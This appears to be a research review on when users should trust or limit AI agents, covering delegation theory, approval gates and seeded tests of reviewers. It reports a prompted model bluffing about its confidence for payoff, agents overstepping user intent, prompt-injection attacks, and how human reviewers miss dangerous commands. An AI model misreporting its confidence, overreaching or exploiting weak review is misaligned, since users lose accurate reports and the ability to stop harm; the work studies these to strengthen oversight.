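Arghal and colleagues prove that always reporting the truth is not an equilibrium for a strategic agent. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could report 0.85 confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. If a failure would make her stop trusting it, a strategic agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, unless it cares mostly about the first fee. There are also equilibria in which the agent understates its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the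 user thinks it is more likely to be strategic than honest.

The user can tolerate some bluffing. If half of all tasks are easy and strategic agents always claim 0.85, she should still act on that claim when she thinks the agent is more than about 44% likely to be honest. Below that, she should do the work herself whatever the agent reports. The reports are then less useful than what the agent knows, like the coarse advice of a biased adviser.

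The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success, so it could not have misjudged its own ability. They ran about 4,000 trials, varying the user's beliefs and the weight of the first round. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

The model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in situations where the theory predicts that an ideal strategist would bluff on all of them. Its reports were mostly consistent with its stated payoff estimates, but those estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. A model that predicted the user's response more accurately might therefore bluff more.

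Even the measured rate can make the reports useless. If every agent is strategic and half of the tasks are easy, a high report in the first round comes with a success rate of just under 60%. That is slightly less than the user needs, so she would do better to ignore the agent.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. Its confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were correct inside the game. On average, it was 0.285 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.139 higher inside it. When the model reported confidence of 0.90 or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

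Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose from the model's behaviour in the first experiment. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so she couldn't recover it even if she knew exactly how the agent bluffs. A sceptical user could therefore recover only about 20% of the possible gains and would still lose about 48%.

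These results show what a model does when it has such an objective, but they provide little evidence of how often deployed models have one. The prompt described the model as strategic and instructed it to maximise its payoff. A formula stood in for the user, and the experiments covered only one model. The amount of bluffing varied with the wording of the prompt but was high under every version. Arghal and colleagues argue that a similar objective could arise unintentionally, because other researchers have found that training on human feedback can make models manipulative or sycophantic.

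A more capable agent reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes their reports is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents have high ability. Even if they all have high ability, she loses 36% of the possible gains. When an agent may profit from acting, she needs something other than its confidence to decide which proposals reach her. For example, a program could send her every deletion, however sure the agent claims to be.

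## Setting limits when the agent's objectives are uncertain

Someone has to decide in advance which actions an agent should always send for review, and the choice depends on what the agent might do without review. In the calculations so far, the principal knew the agent's bias exactly, but the user of an AI agent can at best say which biases are likely and which would be disastrous.

### Delegating everything or one kind of task

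Herrmann and colleagues consider a principal who is unsure of the agent's accuracy, values and reach. They first ask when she should be willing to hand over any decision at all. Their theorem sets a very strict condition. The agent must prefer one action to another whenever she would if she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants.

One of their examples shows why handing over a single kind of decision requires much less. A bet pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and she is convinced that the agent is underconfident, because she believes rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. She can safely let the agent decide about any such bet. At x = 0.5, the agent bets exactly when it is going to rain. At x = 0.9, the agent never bets, and she wouldn't either on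 her own 50% estimate. The two still disagree, because if she learned that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would want to take the bet at 0.9 and the agent would refuse.

The disagreement does harm only when a decision depends on it. Suppose the bet at 0.9 is void whenever the agent's estimate is 40%. The principal would take this bet, since it can only pay 0.1 or nothing, but the agent turns it down. The proof of the theorem constructs a decision like this for every possible disagreement, so it assumes that such decisions can arise. That is reasonable for an agent that may face any kind of decision, but not for one that only books travel.

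### When misalignment changes a decision

In another of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal can open it and get the value inside, or leave it and get 0. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. The agent knows a little more, because it first learns one value that isn't in the box. But it values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

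If it values opening 4 more, it always opens the box, so its information is wasted and she still gets 2. If it values opening 3 less, it opens the box only when it has ruled out −5, and she gets 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92 on average, and she should decide for herself. (The paper's own score makes the agent look worse than this, because its total leaves out two of the gains listed in its table. The conclusion is the same.)

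An agent that shared her values would refuse to open the box only after ruling out 8, and she would get 2.33. If the agent valued opening the box at up to 1 more or up to 1.5 less than she does, it would make the same decisions and she would still get 2.33. The same bias can therefore do harm in one kind of task but not in another.

An agent's reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it, can count for or against delegation. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal with access to three boxes, two of which she has no reason to avoid. Her average payoff per box is 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also reach two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9, so she would gain from delegating even if it charged her 1 per box. Suppose instead that each extra box holds −3 and the agent values every payoff 4 more than she does. It then opens all five boxes, and her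 average falls to −1.13, compared with 0.11 if it could reach only her three.

As Herrmann and colleagues point out, a person could even delegate to an agent that tried to harm her, as long as the worst option open to the agent was better for her than the best she could choose herself. This will rarely happen by chance, but a designer can bring it closer by removing the agent's worst options. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a record, whatever its objectives.

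### The best limit for an unknown bias

In the running example, the best limit for a known bias b is a cap of 1 − b. For any cap c that is at least as large as b, the principal's expected loss is

b²c − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3

If she doesn't know b, she can replace b² and b³ with their averages over the biases she thinks possible. Raising the cap slightly then changes her loss at the rate (average of b²) − (1 − c)², so the best cap is

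c = 1 − √(average of b²)

provided that this is at least as large as every possible bias.

Suppose the bias b is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. Then the average of b² is 0.034, and the best cap is about 0.82.

| Cap | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.5 | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | 0.0340 |
| 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.1420 | 0.0220 |
| 0.82 | 0.0096 | 0.1227 | 0.0209 |
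| 0.50 | 0.0460 | 0.0833 | 0.0497 |

The rare large bias accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average of b² and for 97% of the cap's benefit. A principal who used the average bias of 0.14 would set the cap at 0.86, which is too high because squaring gives large biases more weight. This error matters little, however, because even a cap of 0.90, which is right for the common bias, gives her most of the benefit. Planning only for the large bias is much worse, since a cap of 0.50 leaves her worse off than having no cap.

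An attacker who has planted instructions may make the agent want as much as it can get, so that its bias is larger than any cap. The agent then always chooses the cap, whereas without one there would be no bound on the damage. To allow for this, the formula must count any bias above c as c. If the chance of such an attack is 10% and the bias is otherwise 0.1, the best cap is about 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.025.

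Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, showed that setting one cap for every agent is best when losses grow with the square of the miss or even more steeply. Whatever the possible biases and their probabilities, the principal can't do better by offering the agent a choice of permissions and inferring its bias from what it picks.

A choice does help if her loss is simply proportional to the size of the miss. Suppose that biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely. The best single cap is then 0.75. (Tanner gives 0.7, but with this kind of loss the best cap is one minus the average bias.) Instead, she could let the agent choose between two sets of permissions before it learns the state:

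- anything from 0.1 to 0.75 except the decisions between 0.4 and 0.6
- anything from 0.4 to 0.74

The less biased agent picks the first set because it sometimes wants a low decision. The more biased agent never wants one, so it picks the second set, accepting a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. The gap makes the less biased agent's errors vary more in size without making them larger on average, so it doesn't harm this principal. A principal with squared losses would lose more from the gap than she gained from the lower cap.

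A single cap may also be wrong for an agent that sometimes doesn't know the state. In *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, Semenov (2012) found that the best set of permitted decisions for such an agent has gaps unless the bias is large. In the running example, an uninformed agent would choose 0.5 + b. Forbidding the decisions around that point can push it back towards 0.5, which the principal would choose herself.

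### Without reliable probabilities

The best cap depends on how likely the large bias is, which a user may be unable to estimate. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the largest possible bias, not which states are likely. She judges each rule by its worst-case expected loss.

If the agent's bias could be as large as 0.5, no fixed limit guarantees the human a loss below 0.25. Under any limit that leaves the agent a real choice, the most biased agent can make exactly the decision it wants in some state, and that decision misses her ideal by at least 0.5. Every cap from 0.5 to 1 gives the same guarantee, so she can't use this criterion to choose among them.

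The person delegating can reduce the worst expected loss by choosing the limit at random. In one of the paper's examples, she fixes the decision at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise permits anything from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the worst expected loss to about 0.19. The best random rule lowers it to about 0.17. That rule always permits a default decision of 0.41, never permits anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and sometimes permits a range of higher decisions. The paper proves that the same rule is best whether the bias is known to be 0.5 or could be anything up to 0.5.

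This protection greatly increases the expected loss if the worst case is unlikely. With the probabilities used above and every state equally likely, the simpler random rule has an expected loss of 0.088, which is four times the loss with the best cap and slightly more than the principal would lose by ignoring the agent. She should plan for the worst case only if she can't estimate how likely it is or couldn't survive it.

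In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) take a position between the two. Their decision maker knows the probability that an adviser is truthful but assumes the worst about what it will say when it isn't. She does best by taking advice at face value within a certain region and treating more extreme advice as if it lay on the edge of that region.

In the running example, this gives her both a floor and a ceiling. If the adviser reports the state truthfully 90% of the time, she should follow reports between about 0.24 and 0.76, treat lower ones as 0.24 and treat higher ones as 0.76. Her expected loss is then at most 0.036. If the adviser is truthful no more than half the time, she should ignore its reports. According to *Robust Trust*, she gains nothing by committing to her rule in advance. This differs from the known-bias case, where she gained a lot by promising not to overrule the agent.

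### Reading a proposal from an unknown agent

If the agent's bias is known, an approval gate whose default equals the best cap leads to the same decisions as that cap. Uncertainty about the bias makes each proposal harder to interpret, but this doesn't always matter.

Suppose again that the bias is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 otherwise, and that the agent proposes 0.6. The principal can't tell whether the state is 0.5 or 0.1. If the default is 0.82, she accepts, because the proposal is too high in both cases but the default is even higher. She refuses any proposal above the default, because the agents that would prefer one are, on average, in states closer to the default. The gate still matches the limit as long as she is sure that the agent overreaches.

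If a refusal means that nothing happens, the uncertainty does matter. She should accept the proposal of 0.6 if the state is 0.5 and refuse it if the state is 0.1. The small bias, which implies state 0.5, is nine times as likely as the large one, so the average state given the proposal is 0.46. She therefore accepts every such proposal, including the one in ten that she would most like to stop.

The gate and the limit also lead to different losses when the user doesn't know the direction of the agent's bias. An AI agent may go further than she wants on one task and stop too early on the next. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want 0.1 more or 0.1 less than she does. If she limits it to decisions from 0.1 to 0.9, her expected loss is 0.0087. A gate has only one default. If the default is 0.9, she refuses higher proposals but accepts those below 0.1, because the default would be far worse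 for her. The gate therefore enforces only the upper end of the limit, and her expected loss is 0.0093.

The difference is larger when she suspects the agent of doing too little. Suppose the agent is three times as likely to want 0.1 less than she does as to want 0.1 more, and it proposes 0.85. Given that proposal, the expected state is 0.90, the same as the default, so she refuses. An agent that expects this will change what it proposes, and she will learn less from its proposals. A limit avoids the problem because it applies whatever she suspects.

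Tanner adds that a gate with a single default also falls short whenever the best option is to offer the agent a choice of permissions. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore a further reason to set a fixed limit wherever a program can enforce one.

### Sorting tasks into free, reviewed and forbidden

A user who can't trust an agent with everything has to decide which tasks to delegate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, a set of actions that the agent may take without asking. The agent asks at the boundary, and outside the envelope it must escalate or do nothing. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It asks about an increase close to that cap, and it needs approval to change an international trip. The paper offers definitions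 and ideas for benchmarks but no data, so it doesn't show where a designer should set the boundaries.

The earlier formula for the gain per proposal can help with that. As before, p is the share of harmful proposals, H the harm each one does, G the worth of a good one, q the catch rate, r the false refusal rate and k the cost of reading a proposal. The average value of a proposal is

free: (1 − p)G − pH

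reviewed: (1 − r)(1 − p)G − (1 − q)pH − k

forbidden: 0

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful, a good proposal is worth 1, the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of good proposals, and the time she spends reviewing each proposal is worth 0.05.

| Catch rate (q) | Leave free if the damage is below | Review if it is between | Forbid if it is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 53 | 53 and 107 | 107 |
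| 50% | 16 | 16 and 182 | 182 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 and 910 | 910 |

Review is worthwhile only when the potential harm is moderate. If the harm is mild, review isn't worth the reviewer's time. If it is very severe, the harmful proposals she misses do more damage than all the good ones are worth. A better reviewer widens the moderate range in both directions. If her catch rate is below r + k/((1 − p)G), which is about 8% here, the range disappears and every task should be either delegated without review or forbidden.

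A designer could use these results in the following order.

1. **Estimate the possible loss.** Ask what the agent could do with the access it has if its bias were the largest that seems plausible, including the case where an attacker controls it. The limit calculation shows why this matters, since a bias with a probability of only 10% accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Deciding what is plausible is a matter of judgement.
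2. **Allow for reversibility.** Suppose an action would do damage of 500, but a backup can undo it at a cost of 10 in 95% of cases. The expected damage is then 34.5. With a catch rate of 50%, this moves the task from forbidden to reviewed. A backup that works in 99% of cases brings the damage down to 14.9, and the task can be free. The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to test whether the backup really works.
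3. **Forbid what a program can recognise.** If a rule can separate the dangerous part of a task from the rest, a program should block that part and let the agent do the rest freely. This step follows from the earlier comparison of gates and limits.
4. **Ask what the reviewer can observe.** For the remaining tasks, the catch rate depends on whether she can see the difference between a harmful proposal and a good one. If the difference lies in something only the agent knows, she should forbid the task or require evidence that she can check. The formula shows how high the catch rate must be, but only a test can show how high it is.
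5. **Check combinations.** Armesto and Kolb note that steps which are acceptable one by one can be unacceptable together. A company may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. In the same way, a cap on each purchase needs a cap on the total. None of the models above covers this, because each treats a single decision at a time.

With the old branches, the agent could, without approval, list them and delete local copies of any that are also on the server. A program could block any deletion of the main branch. The agent would need the user's approval to delete other branches from the server, and its request would include when each branch was last changed and by whom, so that she could see which ones her colleagues still need.

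For actions whose danger varies from case to case, Armesto and Kolb suggest that the agent should need more confidence to act when the possible harm is more severe. They don't say how much more. In the terms used here, acting is better than doing nothing only if the probability that the action is good exceeds H/(G + H), which is 98% for damage of 50 and 99.8% for damage of 500. Few systems can estimate their own reliability that precisely, even if they have no reason to exaggerate it.

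The user can revise the sorting as she learns how the agent behaves. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a learning problem in which she tries both delegating and deciding for herself, then favours whichever has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm for such problems converged on the right choice. They warn that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. A user can therefore use it to learn whether an agent tidies local files well enough to be left alone, but she shouldn't use it to learn whether the agent can be trusted with the only copy of the company's customer records.

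## Testing whether reviewers stop harmful proposals

A reviewer's approval rate is easy to calculate from a log, but it is a very poor measure of how many harmful proposals she stops. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful. An attentive reviewer who refuses every harmful proposal and 3% of the good ones has an approval rate of 96.9%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% of proposals at random has an approval rate of 97.0%.

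Claude Code's 97% approval rate is consistent with either reviewer, and also with an agent deterred from making bad proposals. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026, and the rise since then is just as hard to interpret.

The rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

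To measure a catch rate, the tester has to know how many harmful proposals the reviewer saw. In a *seeded test*, the tester therefore places a known harmful proposal among ordinary ones and records whether the reviewer refuses it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the results of such a test in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

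The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed the same throughout. Anthropic attributes the testers' drop to *approval fatigue*, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they answer more of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said that fatigue affects how closely they watch an agent, as do risk, trust and time.

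Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and five out of six would still have gone through. The testers may already have had a habit of approving, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about code that wasn't theirs. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random.

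The testers' 13.6% could be too low or too high an estimate for real users. People working on their own projects have more to lose and know better what they asked for. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often aren't. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to support a change to it.

### What a second reviewer adds

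Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows from those two figures and the totals.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the check approved it, the two would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), 6 more than the 937 that the check stopped alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Those commands were apparently also harder for people to recognise as harmful, so a designer can't predict the benefit of a second reviewer from the two catch rates alone.

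A user reviewing her own work might add more than the testers did, because she knows what she meant by her instructions and a tester in an unfamiliar project doesn't. Anthropic examined the check's mistakes on real actions and found that the check had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code.

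The August study doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would have had a catch rate of 100%. Real users refuse only 3% of Claude Code's prompts, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, users can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's March engineering post gives a false refusal rate of 0.4% for the check, based on 10,000 real actions by its own employees.

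Suppose again that one command in a thousand is harmful. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful commands and refuses 3% of harmless ones, about one in 220 of the reviewer's refusals would stop a harmful command. For a check that catches 89% of harmful commands and refuses 0.4% of harmless ones, about one refusal in five or six would. These are rough estimates, because each combines rates from different sets of commands.

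The check does less well on cases from real work. In the same post, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The designers accepted some of these misses to interrupt less. A fast first filter missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but refused 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which cuts false refusals to 0.4% but lets more of the overeager actions through.

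The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that even in the August study, 11% of the dangerous commands would have passed the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Evidence about having no gate

The August study compares two kinds of gate, so it can't show how much either improves on having no gate. Another test in the same announcement comes closer to measuring that. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection attacks, ten times each, against several models with and without automated review.

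| Model | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against OpenAI's model. Anthropic's models resisted nearly all the attacks without review, so there were almost none left for it to prevent. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model. The figures cover only planted instructions and don't measure how often the same agents would overstep out of eagerness.

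Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show which mode leads to more harm overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged one in a thousand manual sessions but three in a thousand auto mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 6.3 seriously harmful ones per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto mode sessions. That would reverse the ranking. Users may also choose different modes for different tasks.

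### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely, which seems plausible. A user can tell from a plan whether the agent has understood what she wants, which is often hard to tell from a single command.

But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harm. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and a plan gives her many more things to disagree with than a single command does. Testing whether people catch more harm in plans would require putting the same harmful step into a plan for some reviewers and into a single command for others.

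### Independent experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

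One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed 8 required actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
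| A model decides what to refer | 10.0 | 54% |
| Participants set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The experiment measures both how often people approve harmful actions and how often they refuse required ones. Participants who had to review every action refused about 6% of the required ones. People didn't catch more harmful actions when they had fewer actions to review, although fatigue has little time to build up over 18 prompts.

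The participants who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they seldom decided in advance what to allow or forbid. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Every action that touched private data was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If designers let users sort actions into free, reviewed and forbidden, most actions will therefore probably end up under review. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

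The catch rate depends heavily on which actions the test includes. Among participants who had to approve each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, an overstep that few people would mind, but only 21% let it announce their travels publicly. Without the phone call, the group's catch rate would have been 68% instead of 60%.

That is several times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who arguably faced more obvious dangers. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and had already answered questions about their preferences. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, so they had much more reason to keep looking than someone who meets one dangerous command in a long session.

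A browser game produced similar results for coding commands. Players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, across about 409,000 decisions, players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands to access files outside the task, such as stored passwords.

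The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 65% of the time. The command looks routine, but it runs a script defined elsewhere in the project, and the log above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server. Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players chose to take part and had nothing at stake, so these rates are more useful for comparing commands than for predicting how developers behave at work.

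Real accidents also involve prompts that don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the effect (some incidents involved both). Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested attention more broadly, without an approval gate, in *Are You Sure?*. Only 8.6% of their 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

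### Reviewers over several months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects during 2025. It divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers became more lenient only towards AI agents. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period.

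Yu and colleagues think habit explains the leniency better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who became most lenient also reduced their comments the most. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality. A reviewer may also sensibly spend less time on an agent that has usually been right, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Seeding the code with defects would have helped explain the rise in approvals. If reviewers caught as many of these defects in the last month as in the first, the rise would look like a response to better code. A drop in the number caught would mean that review had become weaker, whether through habit or a reasonable decision to save effort.

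### Veto games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on veto games can test whether people will refuse a proposal when they have a clear reason to. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with students in Hong Kong that used a version of the running example. In the veto game, one student knew the state and made a proposal, and a second chose between that proposal and a default of 0.5. A third student, who also knew the state but had the opposite bias to the proposer, could comment. In other sessions, the decision maker received advice from one or two informed students and could choose any option.

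The table converts the decision makers' average losses to the scale of the running example. The delegation column gives their calculated loss if the agent always chooses its ideal option, within the experiment's upper limit of 1.

| Bias | Veto, with a second adviser | Advice from one | Advice from two | Delegation (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0131 | 0.0134 | 0.0094 | 0.0093 |
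| 0.2 | 0.0368 | 0.0383 | 0.0307 | 0.0347 |

In the veto game, the outcome was the default in 21% of rounds with the smaller bias and 44% with the larger one, close to the 20% and 40% that the theory predicts. People therefore do use a veto when, like these decision makers, they face one proposal at a time, have money at stake and hear from someone with a reason to object. The low catch rate in Anthropic's study may be due more to how people encounter the proposals than to a general reluctance to refuse.

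Advice from one student worked far better than the theory predicts. With a bias of 0.1, the students' loss was less than half the 0.0308 expected in even the most informative equilibrium. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a similar result from 466 participants who used either advice or delegation with limits. Informed workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when their interests conflicted. If AI agents are at least as truthful, the equilibrium calculations understate how well advice would work in practice. Neither experiment has a gate with only one informed party, so neither directly tests Dessein's comparison of a veto with delegation.

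### Running a seeded test

An organisation can test its own approval step much as Anthropic did. The testing program should change only the text of a prompt and block the action if the reviewer approves it.

The seeded proposals should resemble harm that the organisation's agent could plausibly do, and they should vary in how hard they are to spot. Some can be obviously destructive. Others can run a harmful script with a familiar name, or use the right command on the wrong target. If the agent is deleting old branches, for example, a seeded proposal could include a branch that a colleague changed yesterday. A few should spread the harm over several approval prompts that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a blind spot of approving actions one at a time.

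Each planted harmful proposal needs a harmless version, such as the same list of branches to delete without the colleague's branch. Otherwise, a reviewer who refuses every deletion will appear excellent.

Fifty seeds are enough for a rough answer. Suppose reviewers refuse 7 of them, so that the measured catch rate p is 0.14 and the number of cases n is 50. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

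(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which here gives

(0.178 ± 0.104) / 1.077, or about 7% to 26%

The gate is clearly weak, but the test can't show whether reviewers catch one harmful proposal in twelve or one in four. If reviewers refused 45 of the 50, the interval would run from 79% to 96%. Detecting a decline during sessions takes many more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the organisation would need about 100 planted harmful proposals early in sessions and another 100 late in them.

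These intervals assume that the cases are independent, so the seeds should be spread over many reviewers. If ten people each answer 50 prompts a day and one prompt in a hundred is a seed, the test takes ten working days and each person sees about five seeds. Adding many more seeds, or showing a warning with each question, would make harm seem common and probably make the reviewers more alert than usual. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) showed such a warning and put unnecessary requests for data into 5 of its 20 permission questions. An organisation that plans to seed permanently can tell its reviewers so, because any extra alertness is then part of how the gate works.

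For every prompt, the program should record how many prompts the reviewer had answered earlier in the session, how long she took, whether she opened the details, and what she decided. When she refuses, it should also record her reason, since she may have refused a dangerous command only because she preferred a different tool. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless twins and ordinary proposals that reviewers refuse. The organisation can put both error rates into the break-even formula.

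To measure whether requiring human approval deters an agent from attempting harmful actions, the organisation can give the agent the same tasks with and without the requirement, in an environment where it can do no damage, and compare what it tries to do. A test that plants harmful proposals for reviewers to catch doesn't measure deterrence, because the agent didn't write those proposals.

| Result | What it argues for |
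| --- | --- |
| Reviewers catch most seeds early in a session but few later on | Fewer prompts |
| Reviewers miss harmful steps in single commands but catch the same steps in plans | Review of plans |
| An automated check catches more of the same seeds and refuses no more of the harmless twins | An automated check |
| Reviewers refuse seeds no more often than harmless twins, and the agent behaves the same without a gate | Removing the gate |

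Showing reviewers fewer prompts will help only if they do well when they are fresh. By Anthropic's figures, even fresh reviewers would miss about 83% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer approves plans, a program must keep the agent to them, because the agent could otherwise run a harmful command that wasn't in the plan. Even if an automated check does better overall, the reviewer should still review the kinds of harmful proposal that she catches and the check misses in tests, particularly where the danger depends on what she meant the agent to do.

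Removing an approval step that doesn't stop harmful proposals saves time, but it doesn't make the agent's actions safe. The organisation then has to decide, based on the possible harm, whether to let the agent do each task without approval or forbid it.
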